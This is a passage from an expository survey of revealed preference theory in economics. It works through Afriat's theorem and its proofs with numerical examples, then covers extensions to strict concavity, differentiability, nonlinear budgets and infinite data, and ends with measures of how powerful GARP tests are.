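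The last case is two purchases on the same level. They have equal utility, so the inequalities hold if neither bundle was strictly cheaper when the consumer bought the other. If xˢ had been strictly cheaper than xᵗ when the consumer bought xᵗ, then xᵗ would be strictly revealed preferred to xˢ. By GARP, which the proof uses only here, no chain of revealed preferences could then lead from xˢ back to xᵗ, so xˢ would be on a later level.

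Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, give a small data set on which the construction is easy to follow.

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of (4, 1) | Cost of (2, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (4, 1) | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 9 | 6 | 5 |

When the consumer bought (4, 1), (2, 2) cost the same and (2, 1) cost less. When the consumer bought (2, 2), (2, 1) again cost less. The levels are therefore 0 for (4, 1), 1 for (2, 2) and 2 for (2, 1). The first purchase gets u = 0 and λ = 1. This limits the utility of (2, 2) to at most 0 + (6 − 6) = 0, so the second purchase also gets u = 0, and λ = 1 is large enough. The first two purchases limit the utility of (2, 1) to at most 0 + (4 − 6) and 0 + (6 − 8), both −2, so the third purchase gets u = −2. At the third purchase's prices, (4, 1) cost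 4 more than (2, 1) and (2, 2) cost 1 more, so λ must satisfy 0 ≤ −2 + 4λ and 0 ≤ −2 + λ. The smallest λ that satisfies both is 2.

The formula then gives

U = min{ x₁ + 2x₂ − 6, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 8, 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 12 }.

For a consumer with this utility function, each of the first two units of good 1 is worth 4, every further unit is worth 1, and each unit of good 2 is worth 2. With 8 to spend at prices (2, 2), the consumer does best by buying two units of good 1 and spending the rest on good 2, which gives the bundle (2, 2). At the other two price lists, the purchased bundle is one of several optimal bundles.

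Polisson and Renou find a different solution by starting from a preference that ranks (4, 1) above (2, 2) and (2, 2) above (2, 1). Their utilities are 3/4, 1/2 and 0, with λ equal to 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Both solutions fit the purchases, but (4, 1) and (2, 2) are equally good in only one of them. In *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003) warn against reading too much into the constructed utility function. If the consumer could never afford any of the other observed bundles when making a purchase, the inequalities have a solution for every possible ordering of the bundles.

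The ratio of the last two λ's is 2 in both solutions, and it cannot be lower. The inequalities for the second and third purchases are u₃ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂ and u₂ ≤ u₃ + λ₃, and adding them gives λ₃ ≥ 2λ₂. If every λ were 1, the cost differences around this loop would add up to −2 + 1 = −1, and no utility levels would satisfy the inequalities. Fostel and colleagues interpret the theorem in terms of such loops. The Afriat inequalities have a solution if multiplying the cost differences by suitable positive λ's leaves no loop with a negative total. GARP rules out loops with at least one negative difference and no positive ones. Loops of mixed sign may still have negative totals before the multiplication, as this one does, but under GARP some set of positive λ's always makes every total zero or positive.

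### What Diewert and Varian added

Fostel and colleagues point out that Afriat's original proof, which adds purchases one at a time, is correct only if no two different bundles on the list cost the same at the observed prices. The proof adds a purchase made when all the earlier bundles cost more than the one bought, then raises its λ until the inequalities hold. If an earlier bundle cost exactly the same, λ is multiplied by zero in that bundle's inequality, so raising it has no effect.

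Erwin Diewert in 1973 and Hal Varian in 1982 gave correct proofs that cover ties, though both proofs sometimes have to add several tied purchases in one step. Diewert also connected the theorem to a linear programming problem. Varian's *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982) replaced Afriat's condition, cyclical consistency, with the equivalent GARP and gave a fast way to check it. Varian also showed how to recover preferences and forecast demand from the same data without choosing a formula for either. Fostel and colleagues later found a proof that adds one purchase at a time even when there are ties.

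### Two ways to run the test

One method is to solve the Afriat inequalities by linear programming. With T purchases there are 2T unknowns and T(T − 1) inequalities. Multiplying every u and λ in a solution by the same positive number gives another solution, so the economist can replace the condition λ > 0 with λ ≥ 1, which a linear program can handle. If the program finds a solution, the economist can put it into the formula for U.

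Fostel and colleagues use linear programming duality to prove that GARP fails if there is no solution. In that case, there are nonnegative weights on the links between purchases such that the incoming and outgoing weights at each purchase have the same total. The weighted cost differences on each purchase's outgoing links also add up to zero or less, and to less than zero for at least one purchase. Once all loops made up only of exact ties have been removed from the weights, one can start at a purchase with a negative total, follow a link to a cheaper bundle, and then keep following links to bundles that cost no more. The list is finite, so this path must eventually return to a purchase it has already visited. The resulting cycle contains a strict link and so violates GARP.

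Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a smaller system, which they call the Varian inequalities, with only one unknown Vₜ for each purchase. It requires Vₜ ≥ Vₛ if xˢ was affordable when the consumer bought xᵗ, and Vₜ > Vₛ if xˢ was strictly cheaper than xᵗ at the prices the consumer then faced. These numbers rank the purchased bundles, but without the λ's they do not directly give a concave utility function.

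The other method looks for cycles. There are too many to check one by one, since fifty purchases can form more than 10⁶² cycles that pass through all fifty, so Varian's method computes the *transitive closure* of the revealed preference relation, which contains a pair of purchases whenever a chain of any length connects them. It starts with a table that marks each pair (s, t) for which xᵗ was affordable when the consumer bought xˢ. Then, for each purchase k in turn, it marks every pair (s, t) for which (s, k) and (k, t) are both marked. This takes about T³ steps, or 125,000 for fifty purchases. GARP fails exactly when the finished table marks a pair (s, t) and xˢ was strictly cheaper than xᵗ when the consumer bought xᵗ.

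The search for cycles uses only the signs of the cost differences. Whether the linear program has a solution also depends only on these signs, and *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) uses this fact to develop a version of the Afriat inequalities. The formula for U still requires the actual costs.

### Three purchases and three ties

The following example satisfies GARP but violates SARP. A consumer makes three purchases of three goods, each for a total of 8.

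| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 2) | A = (1, 2, 2) | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| (2, 2, 1) | B = (2, 1, 2) | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| (1, 2, 2) | C = (2, 2, 1) | 9 | 8 | 8 |

When the consumer bought A, C would have cost the same, so A is revealed preferred to C. Likewise, C is revealed preferred to B, and B to A. These comparisons form a cycle, but none of them is strict because no alternative ever cost less than 8, so GARP holds. Chains of revealed preference connect each bundle to the others in both directions, so all three are on level 0, and the construction gives u = 0 and λ = 1 for each. Each Afriat inequality is then either 0 ≤ 0 or 0 ≤ 1.

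With these numbers, the utility of a bundle is the lowest of its three costs, minus 8. Leaving out the constant, we get

U = 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − max(x₁, x₂, x₃),

which equals 8 for A, B and C. At prices (2, 1, 2), the cost of a bundle is 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − x₂. With 8 to spend, the consumer is therefore indifferent among all bundles that cost 8 and contain at least as much of good 2 as of either other good. These include A and C, and also eight units of good 2 alone.

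Any other utility function that rationalizes the purchases must also assign the three bundles equal utility, because the cycle gives U(A) ≥ U(C) ≥ U(B) ≥ U(A). If every budget had a single best bundle, these inequalities would be strict, and U(A) would be greater than itself. The purchases are therefore compatible with utility maximization but not with single-valued demand.

A small change in the first price list would alter the result. At prices (2, 1, 2.1), A would have cost 8.2 and C only 8.1, so the link from A to C would be strict and GARP would fail. At prices (2.1, 1, 2), A would have cost 8.1 and C 8.2, so C would have been too expensive, the cycle would break, and even SARP would hold.

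### When every budget has a single best bundle

For single-valued demand, SARP replaces GARP. Matzkin and Richter (1987) proved in *Testing Strictly Concave Rationality* that a finite list of purchases satisfies SARP if and only if it could have come from maximizing a continuous, strictly concave and strictly increasing utility function. Under strict concavity, a mixture of two different, equally good bundles is better than either, so the purchased bundle is the only best one in its budget.

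The Afriat inequalities change in the same way. For any two different bundles the inequality becomes strict,

uₛ < uₜ + λₜ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ),

and occasions on which the consumer bought the same bundle must have the same u. In the example with three ties, this would require u to fall at every step from A to C to B and back to A, so there is no solution. If SARP holds, the construction by levels still works once it leaves a gap of 1 between each later utility and its limit.

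Afriat's formula gives a utility function with flat pieces, and a budget plane that lies along one of them has many best bundles. The strict inequalities leave room to curve these pieces. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a way to do this, which subtracts from the limit of each purchase t a small multiple of a strictly convex function that is zero at xᵗ and positive everywhere else. If the multiple is small enough, all the limits still increase with every quantity, and at each purchased bundle none of them falls below that bundle's utility.

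Lee and Wong (2005), in *Revealed preference and differentiable demand*, strengthened the result by constructing a utility function of this kind whose demand function is infinitely differentiable. Any finite list that satisfies SARP could therefore come from a consumer with smooth demand. Matzkin and Richter also found that, on a finite list, maximizing preferences that satisfy only certain weakened forms of transitivity has the same observable consequences as maximizing a strictly concave, strictly increasing utility function. Assuming less about preferences therefore does not always make the test easier to pass.

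### When the utility function has to be differentiable

Smooth demand does not require smooth utility. Suppose a consumer buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 2) and again at prices (2, 1). SARP holds because the consumer has bought only one bundle. But if the utility function were differentiable and concave, its marginal utilities at (1, 1) would have to be proportional to prices both times, so their ratio would have to be both 1 : 2 and 2 : 1, which is impossible. The indifference curve through (1, 1) must therefore have a kink.

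Rochet and Chiappori (1987) proved in *Revealed Preferences and Differentiable Demand* that if the purchases satisfy SARP, and the consumer never buys the same bundle at two different sets of relative prices, then an infinitely differentiable, strictly concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes them. Their utility function was defined only on a bounded set of bundles, but Matzkin and Richter extended the result to all bundles.

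The extra condition is also necessary if every purchase includes some of every good. Otherwise, a consumer with a smooth utility function can violate it. For example, a consumer with utility U = 2x₁ + x₂ and an income of 2 buys (2, 0) at prices (1, 1) and again at prices (1, 2). Good 2 was already not worth its price, so raising that price doesn't change the purchase.

Dziewulski and colleagues report that in 2023 Ugarte found the exact condition for purchases to fit a differentiable, concave utility function that may have flat pieces. The three ties fail this test too. A and C have the same utility and both cost 8 at prices (2, 1, 2), so C was also a best bundle when the consumer bought A, and its marginal utilities must be in the ratio 2 : 1 : 2. But the consumer bought C at prices (1, 2, 2), which requires the ratio 1 : 2 : 2.

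### Budgets that are not straight

So far each unit of a good has had a fixed price. In practice, shops give quantity discounts, tax brackets change how much consumption an extra hour of work pays for, and interest rates for borrowing and saving differ. Forges and Minelli (2006), in *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets*, extended the theorem to such cases. Let cₜ(x) be the cost of the bundle x under the price schedule on occasion t, where cₜ is continuous and increases with the quantities. A bundle is revealed preferred to another if the other would have cost no more under the schedule, and GARP keeps the same form. It holds if and only if the inequalities

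uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ (cₜ(xˢ) − cₜ(xᵗ))

have a solution with every λₜ positive. The function U(x) = minₜ { uₜ + λₜ(cₜ(x) − cₜ(xᵗ)) } then rationalizes the purchases, for the same reasons as before.

The test doesn't require a price schedule. Forges and Minelli allow any closed and bounded budget set that includes a bundle with some of every good and, for each bundle it includes, all smaller ones. Instead of a bundle's cost, they use the factor by which the whole set would have to be scaled to put that bundle on its boundary.

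Unlike in the original theorem, U need not be concave, and there may be no concave utility function that explains the purchases. Suppose each extra unit of a good costs more than the last. On one occasion, a bundle costs 2x₁² + x₂², and the consumer buys (1, 3) for 11. On another, it costs x₁² + 2x₂², and the consumer buys (3, 1), also for 11. Each bundle would have cost 19 when the consumer bought the other, so the purchases reveal no preference between them, and GARP holds.

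But suppose the consumer has a concave, locally nonsatiated utility function, and (3, 1) is at least as good as (1, 3). Then (1.5, 2.5), which lies a quarter of the way from (1, 3) to (3, 1), is also at least as good as (1, 3). It would have cost only 10.75 on the first occasion, so the consumer could have afforded something slightly better, and (1, 3) was not a best choice. Hence (1, 3) is strictly better than (3, 1). The same argument on the second occasion shows that (3, 1) is strictly better than (1, 3), a contradiction. No such utility function can therefore rationalize both purchases, although the increasing but nonconcave function U = min{2x₁² + x₂², x₁² + 2x₂²} does.

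For convex budgets with a smooth boundary at the chosen bundle, as in this example, Forges and Minelli give a simple test for concavity. The economist replaces each budget with the straight one that touches it at the purchased bundle, and checks GARP again. Here the straight budgets have price ratios 2 : 3 and 3 : 2. At prices (2, 3), the purchased bundle (1, 3) costs 11 and (3, 1) costs 9. At prices (3, 2), the purchased bundle is (3, 1) and the costs are reversed, so GARP fails. *Revealed preference analysis for convex rationalizations on nonlinear budget sets* (Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, 2012) derives conditions for budgets of more general shapes, and an economist can check many of these conditions by linear programming.

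When quantity discounts make each extra unit cost less than the last, the cost functions are concave, and so is the minimum in the formula for U. Purchases that satisfy GARP under such price schedules therefore have a concave rationalization, as they do at constant prices.

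## What changes when some choices are missing?

The integrability theorem and Afriat's theorem assume such different data that comparing them does not easily show what changes when choices are missing. Reny (2015), in *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior*, proved a result for any set of purchases, from a single purchase to a complete demand function. The data satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function rationalizes them and gives strictly less utility to every bundle that was strictly cheaper than the one chosen. This function can always be *quasiconcave*, which means that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two.

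A GARP violation is a finite cycle, so if a demand function is inconsistent with utility maximization, some finite set of its purchases shows the inconsistency. An economist who observes only finitely many purchases may not have observed such a set.

Reny's proof avoids Afriat's λ's. For a finite list, it starts with a bundle that was affordable on some occasion and calculates how much less it cost than the bundle purchased then. It repeats this for the purchased bundle and continues along the chain. The utility of the original bundle is minus the largest total saving along any such chain, and bundles that were never affordable get a positive number. In Polisson and Renou's data set, this gives 0 for (4, 1), 0 for (2, 2) and −2 for (2, 1), the same utilities as the construction by levels. Reny then takes a limit over finite lists to cover infinite data.

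### Concavity

A concave utility function can rationalize any finite list of choices that satisfies GARP, but this may fail for an infinite list. In Reny's example, the consumer maximizes U = x₂ + √(x₁ + x₂²). The bundles with utility u lie on the straight line x₁ + 2ux₂ = u², and the consumer buys each of them at prices (1, 2u). These purchases satisfy GARP because U rationalizes them, but no concave utility function does.

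The Afriat inequalities show why no concave utility function rationalizes these choices. Such a function would give equal utility to all bundles on the same line, since they cost the same when the consumer bought them. Take two lines with utilities u < u′, and let λ and λ′ be the marginal utilities of money on them.

- At the lower line's prices, the bundle (0, u′/2) on the upper line costs only u(u′ − u) more than the bundles on the lower line. The difference in utility is therefore at most λu(u′ − u).
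- At the upper line's prices, the bundle (u², 0) on the lower line costs u′² − u² less than the bundles on the upper line. The difference in utility is therefore at least λ′(u′² − u²).

Together these give λ′ ≤ λu/(u + u′), so λ more than halves between any two lines, however close they are. A finite list of lines can satisfy this. With lines at u = 1, 2 and 3, for example, the λ's could be 1, 1/3 and 2/15. But there are infinitely many lines between u = 1 and u = 2, so λ at u = 2 would have to be smaller than every positive number.

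Quasiconcavity, unlike concavity, places no additional restriction on the data, even with infinitely many purchases at constant prices. *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) traces this to the shape of the budgets. The bundles outside an ordinary budget form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two unaffordable bundles is also unaffordable. Whenever the budgets have this property, and the bundles that are not strictly inside them also form a convex set, GARP guarantees that a strictly increasing, convex preference, the kind a quasiconcave function would represent, can explain the purchases. Quantity discounts can produce such budgets.

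For budgets of other shapes, convexity is testable, and Quah and Tang give a test that works for any finite list of purchases. Under a convex preference, all mixtures of a group of purchased bundles are at least as good as the worst bundle in the group. So are any bundles revealed preferred to one of these mixtures, and any mixtures of those bundles. The group must therefore contain at least one bundle that is not strictly revealed preferred to anything in this enlarged set. The economist starts with all the purchased bundles, removes those that meet this condition, and repeats the step with the rest. The purchases fit a strictly increasing, convex preference if this process removes every bundle. It takes at most as many rounds as there are purchases.

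### Continuity

A consumer with a continuous utility function and a single best bundle in every budget has a demand function without jumps. An economist who knows the whole function can therefore refute continuity by finding a jump, but a finite list never shows one. An infinite list can, even when it satisfies GARP, as another of Reny's examples demonstrates. A consumer makes the following purchases:

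- At prices (1, 1), the consumer buys (1, 0) on one occasion and (0, 1) on another.
- At prices (1, 2), for every n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, the consumer buys (3/n, 1 − 2/n), which costs 2 − 1/n.

These purchases satisfy GARP because an increasing utility function rationalizes them. This function equals x₁ + x₂ if that sum is at most 1, and x₁ + 2x₂ otherwise.

Any utility function V that rationalizes the purchases must give (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same utility, since the consumer bought both at prices where they cost the same. At prices (1, 2), the bundle (1, 0) costs 1, but the consumer spent 1.5 on (1.5, 0), the purchase for n = 2, so V(1.5, 0) > V(1, 0). The later bundles cost more still, so each has a higher utility than the one before. But they approach (0, 1), whose utility is only V(1, 0). V therefore drops suddenly at (0, 1), so it is not *upper semicontinuous*.

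Upper semicontinuity guarantees that every closed and bounded set of bundles contains a best one. Here, a consumer who had to choose from (0, 1) and all the bundles bought at prices (1, 2) would have no best choice, since each bundle bought at those prices is worse than the next.

If the list stopped at n = 1,000, Afriat's theorem would provide a continuous, concave utility function, though it would have to rise steeply between (0, 1) and the last bundle, (0.003, 0.998). Reny also gives a condition under which an infinite record fits an upper semicontinuous utility function. For every purchase, the record must contain others at the same prices, with slightly higher spending, whose bundles come arbitrarily close to the original bundle. A demand function that is continuous in income satisfies this condition. In the example, the consumer never spends more than 1 at prices (1, 1), so the condition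 fails.

Continuity can also fail on a finite list if the preference must be convex as well and the budgets are not straight. In an example by Quah and Tang, a consumer buys (0, 3) from one budget and (6, 0) from another, and (6, 0) is strictly better. The line between the two bundles touches the edge of the first budget at a point in between. If the preference were continuous, a bundle slightly smaller than (6, 0) would still be better than (0, 3). By convexity, all mixtures of that smaller bundle with (0, 3) would be at least as good as (0, 3). But some of these mixtures lie strictly inside the first budget, so the consumer could have afforded something better than (0, 3). The example contradicts a 2014 theorem by Cherchye and colleagues, which implied that requiring continuity adds no restriction in such cases.

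### Differentiability

An economist can test whether the utility function is differentiable even with a finite list of purchases, as the example of the consumer who bought (1, 1) at two different price ratios showed. If the purchases satisfy SARP, however, the economist can reject differentiability only if the same bundle was bought at two different price ratios. Suppose a consumer always buys equal amounts of two goods, m/(p₁ + p₂) of each. An economist who knows this demand function can see that the consumer buys (1, 1) at many different relative prices. If the economist has only a list with one purchase each of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), then by Rochet and Chiappori's theorem an infinitely differentiable utility function rationalizes it.

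A finite list of choices can't be used to test whether *demand* is differentiable, because Lee and Wong found a smooth demand function for every list that satisfies SARP. Any kink is visible when the whole demand function is observed.

### The empirical content of a theory

In *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya define the empirical content of a theory as the least restrictive theory that is observationally equivalent to it. The empirical content keeps all the claims that a finite data set could refute and drops the others. They prove that axioms that each forbid a finite combination of observations capture it exactly.

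GARP has this form. For every number n, it rules out the combination

x¹ R x², x² R x³, …, xⁿ⁻¹ R xⁿ and xⁿ P x¹,

where R stands for "revealed preferred to" and P for "strictly revealed preferred to". There is a separate axiom for each n. A finite list of axioms is enough only if there is an upper limit on the size of the data set needed for a refutation. For WARP the limit is two purchases, but for GARP there is none, since the shortest cycle can be arbitrarily long.

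Afriat's theorem implies that any finite data set that fits a preference respecting both kinds of revealed comparison also fits a concave, increasing utility function. In this framework, the empirical content of the theory with concave utility is therefore the theory with preferences alone. The consumer with straight indifference lines has no concave utility function, but no one could detect this from a finite number of their purchases.

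The existence of a utility function is another claim without empirical content. Someone with *lexicographic* preferences over two goods always prefers the bundle with more of good 1 and considers good 2 only to break ties. No utility function represents this preference, but no finite set of comparisons can show that. In a market, this consumer spends everything on good 1, as would someone with the utility function U = x₁, so we cannot tell them apart even if we know their complete demand functions.

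Whether a theory can be refuted depends on what the economist can observe. Karl Popper's example was the claim that all swans are white, which a single black swan refutes. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya point out that this works only if the observer can record that a swan is not white. Likewise, the theory of preference maximization has empirical content only if the data can show that x is *not* at least as good as y. If a consumer bought x and y at different times, each when the other was too expensive, those purchases don't show this.

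Two assumptions can also have more empirical content together than separately. Neither local nonsatiation nor weak rationalization rules out any purchases on its own, but together they imply GARP. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya prove that this can happen only if at least one of the assumptions has implications that no data set could refute.

### When the economist sees every best option

Richter's theorem on strong rationalization assumes that the economist sees every best option in each menu. Any available option that the person did not choose must then be worse than the chosen ones, so the data contain strict comparisons even without prices. Richter's *congruence axiom* requires that if the person chose y from a menu containing x, and a chain of choices reveals x to be at least as good as y, then the person also chose x from that menu.

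Suppose someone chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, and is happy with either option from {a, c}. The last two choices imply that b is at least as good as c and c is at least as good as a, so b is at least as good as a. The congruence axiom then requires b to be chosen from {a, b} as well. If the economist has seen all the best options, these choices refute preference maximization. If the economist may have seen only some of them, as Afriat assumed, the person could be indifferent among all three. The same is true of the three purchases with ties that satisfy GARP but violate SARP.

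*A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2016) treats both assumptions in a single framework. It starts with an order that everyone's preference has to respect, such as "more of any good is better", and lets each step in a chain be either a revealed comparison or a comparison by this order.

Under weak rationalization, a preference that respects the order fits the choices if and only if no chain leads from x to y whenever the order ranks y strictly above x. With "more is better" and ordinary budgets, this condition is GARP. If the order ranks no two different options, the condition always holds, so weak rationalization has no empirical content. Under strong rationalization, the choices must also satisfy the congruence axiom with the extended chains. If the order ranks no two different options, this is Richter's theorem.

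If there are finitely many menus, and the order and the sets of options meet some regularity conditions, a continuous utility function exists in both cases. One also exists if the economist knows how a consumer's purchases vary with income at finitely many price lists, as long as those purchases vary continuously with income.

A richer order makes the test stricter. Suppose a consumer buys amounts of money to receive in each of two equally likely states. At prices (1, 2), the consumer buys (1, 2) for 5. A single purchase can't violate GARP. But (2, 1) offers the same chances of receiving 1 or 2 and costs only 4, so the consumer could have afforded (2.5, 1), which is better than (1, 2) for anyone who cares only about the amounts and their probabilities. The purchase is therefore inconsistent with every preference that respects *first-order stochastic dominance*, which ranks one gamble above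 another if it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every amount, and a higher chance for some amount.

Whether the economist sees ties also determines whether convexity is testable. Suppose a consumer buys two different bundles at the same prices and income. A convex preference can explain both purchases if other bundles may have been equally good, but not if those two were the only best bundles, because any mixture of them would have been just as good and also affordable. Quah and Tang show that, with ordinary budgets, the choices come from a strictly increasing, convex preference if and only if they satisfy the congruence axiom and the chosen set from each budget includes all mixtures of its members.

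### How much of the preference do the choices reveal?

Mas-Colell proved in 1978 that only one preference fits the whole demand function if demand does not change too fast with income and satisfies a condition at the boundary. Many preferences usually fit a finite list of choices. Varian used the term recoverability for the problem of finding the comparisons on which they all agree.

Nishimura and colleagues show that every continuous, strictly increasing utility function that rationalizes the purchases ranks x at least as high as y if and only if a chain of comparisons leads from x to y. Each step in the chain is either a revealed comparison or a comparison by "more is better". In Polisson and Renou's data set, (5, 1) is better than (2, 2) because it contains more than (4, 1), which the consumer bought when (2, 2) cost the same. But no chain connects (5, 1) and (3, 3) in either direction,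 so some of these utility functions rank (5, 1) higher and others rank (3, 3) higher.

Assuming concavity would let the economist infer more, even though it doesn't affect the test. The bundle (3, 1.5) is halfway between (4, 1) and (2, 2), and (4, 1) is at least as good as (2, 2). Under any concave utility function, (3, 1.5) is therefore also at least as good as (2, 2). Without concavity, no chain leads from (3, 1.5) to (2, 2), so (2, 2) could be better. Finite data can never show whether the additional conclusion is right. Nishimura and colleagues mention that it could be wrong for consumers who like risk.

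### When more observations determine the preference

Mas-Colell also showed that, under the same conditions, the preferences that fit longer and longer lists of purchases converge to the consumer's preference, provided that the lists are rich enough. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert prove a similar result for experiments in which a person chooses between two alternatives at a time. The economist sees only one choice from each pair, so ties remain hidden. Besides some regularity of the set of alternatives, the result requires three conditions:

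- The preferences under consideration are *locally strict*. If x is at least as good as y, there are alternatives arbitrarily close to x and y for which the preference is strict.
- The set of these preferences is closed, so a sequence of them cannot converge to a preference outside the set.
- The alternatives in the experiment eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible alternative, and the person eventually chooses between every two of them.

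Any preferences from the set that fit the growing data then converge to the same limit. If the person has a preference in the set, the limit is the person's preference.

An example shows why the set has to be closed. The alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1, the person prefers larger numbers, and the experiment never includes 0 itself. For each k, one utility function falls in a straight line from 1 at 0 to 0 at 1/k, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 1. After any number of choices, this function fits all of them if k is large enough, because it is wrong only about numbers below 1/k. But as k grows, the preferences converge to one in which 0 is as good as every other number. This limit is not locally strict, so the set of all locally strict preferences on these numbers is not closed. The economist can avoid the problem by restricting the preferences further, for example to those from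 a compact set of continuous utility functions, as long as they are all locally strict.

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert also allow for mistakes. The economist draws the pairs at random, and the person chooses the better alternative with probability greater than one half. The estimate is the preference that contradicts the fewest choices. It converges in probability to the person's preference if the three conditions hold in a slightly different form, in which the random draws can produce alternatives near any given one and almost never produce a tie. The economist need not know how often the person makes mistakes or how this depends on the alternatives.

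## How much can a finite test detect?

Purchases can satisfy GARP because the consumer has a stable preference, or because the budgets leave so little room for a cycle that almost any purchases would pass. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, explain this problem by comparing the purchases the theory allows with all those the consumer could have made. If the theory allows nearly all of them, a pass is weak evidence of a stable preference. Economists therefore calculate how demanding a test is before they interpret a pass, and they measure how serious the violation is when a consumer fails.

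### The chance that random choices fail

Gary Becker wrote in 1962 about consumers who pick a random point on their budget line. In 1987 Stephen Bronars used this idea to measure a test's *power*, the probability that such a consumer violates GARP on the budgets in the data when every division of the money among the goods is equally likely.

Suppose a consumer has 4 to spend, first at prices (2, 1) and then at prices (1, 2). The two budget lines cross at (4/3, 4/3). The third of the first line between this point and (2, 0) lies inside the second budget, and the third of the second line between the crossing and (0, 2) lies inside the first budget. The purchases violate GARP when both come from these segments, unless both are the crossing point itself. A consumer who chooses independently and uniformly at random on each line therefore violates GARP with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the test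 has a power of about 0.11 against random choice.

Reinhard Selten (1991) defined the *area* of a theory as the size of the set of outcomes it allows, relative to the set of all feasible outcomes. In the example, the area of GARP is 8/9. With uniformly random choices, the area always equals one minus Bronars's power, but the definition of the area requires no assumption about how irrational people choose.

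A test has no power if the budgets don't cross. If the consumer had 10 to spend at prices (1, 2), every bundle on the second budget line would cost at least 5 at the first prices, so no two purchases could contradict each other. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, note that GARP can have low power when spending varies a lot relative to prices. They used supermarket purchases partly because prices there change often relative to spending.

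Selten proposed measuring a theory's *predictive success* by subtracting the area from the pass rate. If 95% of consumers pass a test with an area of 0.93, the score is 0.02, barely better than for random choice. If 60% pass a test with an area of 0.10, the score is 0.50. Beatty and Crawford (2010), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, applied the measure to a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers. They concluded that it can radically change how well economic theory appears to perform.

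### Why more goods make the test weaker

Crawford and Tian (2026) show in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that the test usually becomes easier to pass as the number of goods grows. In their example with two budgets and two goods, the area, meaning the share of possible choices that pass the test, is 40/49, or about 0.82. Adding a third good raises it to about 0.95.

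The example with budgets of 4 shows why. If each good is replaced with a group of goods that all have the same price, the purchases violate GARP only if the consumer spends at least two-thirds of the money on whichever group is more expensive, both times. With one good in each group, a random consumer has a one-third chance of doing this each time. With five goods in each group, the share spent on a group is usually closer to one half, and the probability falls to 14%. With ten in each group, it is 6.5%. The power of the test is the square of this probability, so it falls from 11% with two goods to 2.1% with ten and 0.4% with twenty.

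Crawford and Tian's theorem holds the number of purchases fixed and lets the number of goods K grow. For each pair of occasions, they divide the price of each good on one occasion by its price on the other, after expressing both as fractions of income. The theorem has two assumptions:

- All these ratios stay between two positive numbers a and b, however many goods there are.
- In every possible cycle of purchases, at least one link has an average ratio of 1 + ε or more, where ε is positive and does not shrink as goods are added.

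The area is then at least 1 − C·exp(−cK), where C is the number of possible cycles and c = ε²/(4(b − a)²). It approaches one exponentially fast as K grows.

If a consumer buys x on one occasion and y on another, x is revealed preferred to y when the ratios of first-occasion to second-occasion prices, weighted by the budget shares in y, average at most one. In a cycle of revealed preferences, the ratios for each good multiply to one, so their unweighted averages can't all be below one, and at least one is above one if relative prices vary. In that comparison, the consumer must have spent disproportionately on goods that were relatively expensive when bought. With many goods, very few of the possible divisions of a budget are uneven enough for this to happen.

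The bound in the theorem can be very loose. In the example with twenty goods, the price ratios are 1/2 and 2, so ε is 0.25 and the bound guarantees an area of only 0.13, while the actual area is 0.996. The theorem also describes what happens as K grows without limit, so adding a single good could lower the area.

Crawford and Tian simulated how fast the area grows with the number of goods, using about as much price variation as in grocery data from 2,100 Denver-area households between 1993 and 1995. With 10 purchases, the area exceeds 0.9 with 9 goods and 0.95 with 11. Doubling the number of purchases to 20 only raises the number of goods needed to 13 and 15. Even with 50 purchases, the area reaches 0.95 by 20 goods. Less variable prices shrink the area more than extra purchases do, because budget lines that lie close together cross more often. With 25 purchases, halving the standard deviation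 in the simulations raises the number of goods needed for an area of 0.9 from 14 to 42.

Economists can also strengthen the test by assuming more about preferences, for example that a consumer's ranking of the goods within a group doesn't depend on purchases outside it. With 24 goods and ten purchases, this assumption reduces the area from 0.9996 to at most 0.73 for three groups of eight goods, and to at most 0.07 for six groups of four. A consumer who fails the stricter test may still have a stable preference, because the assumption about groups may be false.

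### Other ways to judge a pass

Uniformly random choice is only one of many possible alternatives to rationality, and Crawford and De Rock see no obvious benchmark among them. In 2013, James Andreoni, Benjamin Gillen and William Harbaugh suggested drawing the random choices from those that people in the data actually made, which gives a more realistic benchmark.

They also proposed the *Afriat Power Index*, which needs no model of irrational behaviour. It measures how much the budgets in a consistent record would have to change to produce a violation. Suppose a consumer with a budget of 4 on each occasion buys (1, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 1) at prices (1, 2). This record satisfies GARP, but each bundle would have cost 5 on the other occasion, so budgets 25% larger would bring both within reach. If the consumer had bought (0, 4) and then (4, 0), the record would also satisfy GARP, but the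 budgets would have to double.

Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, ask how many purchases it takes to detect a consumer whose demand is at least a given distance from every rational demand function. They assume that prices and incomes are drawn at random and that demand changes no faster than some known rate. With enough purchases, any demand function that fits them and respects the same limit is then probably close to the consumer's actual demand, even at budgets the consumer never faced. If one such function is rational, the consumer is probably close to rational. They give numbers of purchases sufficient for any desired probability of detection. They describe their results as mainly theoretical, since economists may not know how fast demand can change or how prices are drawn.

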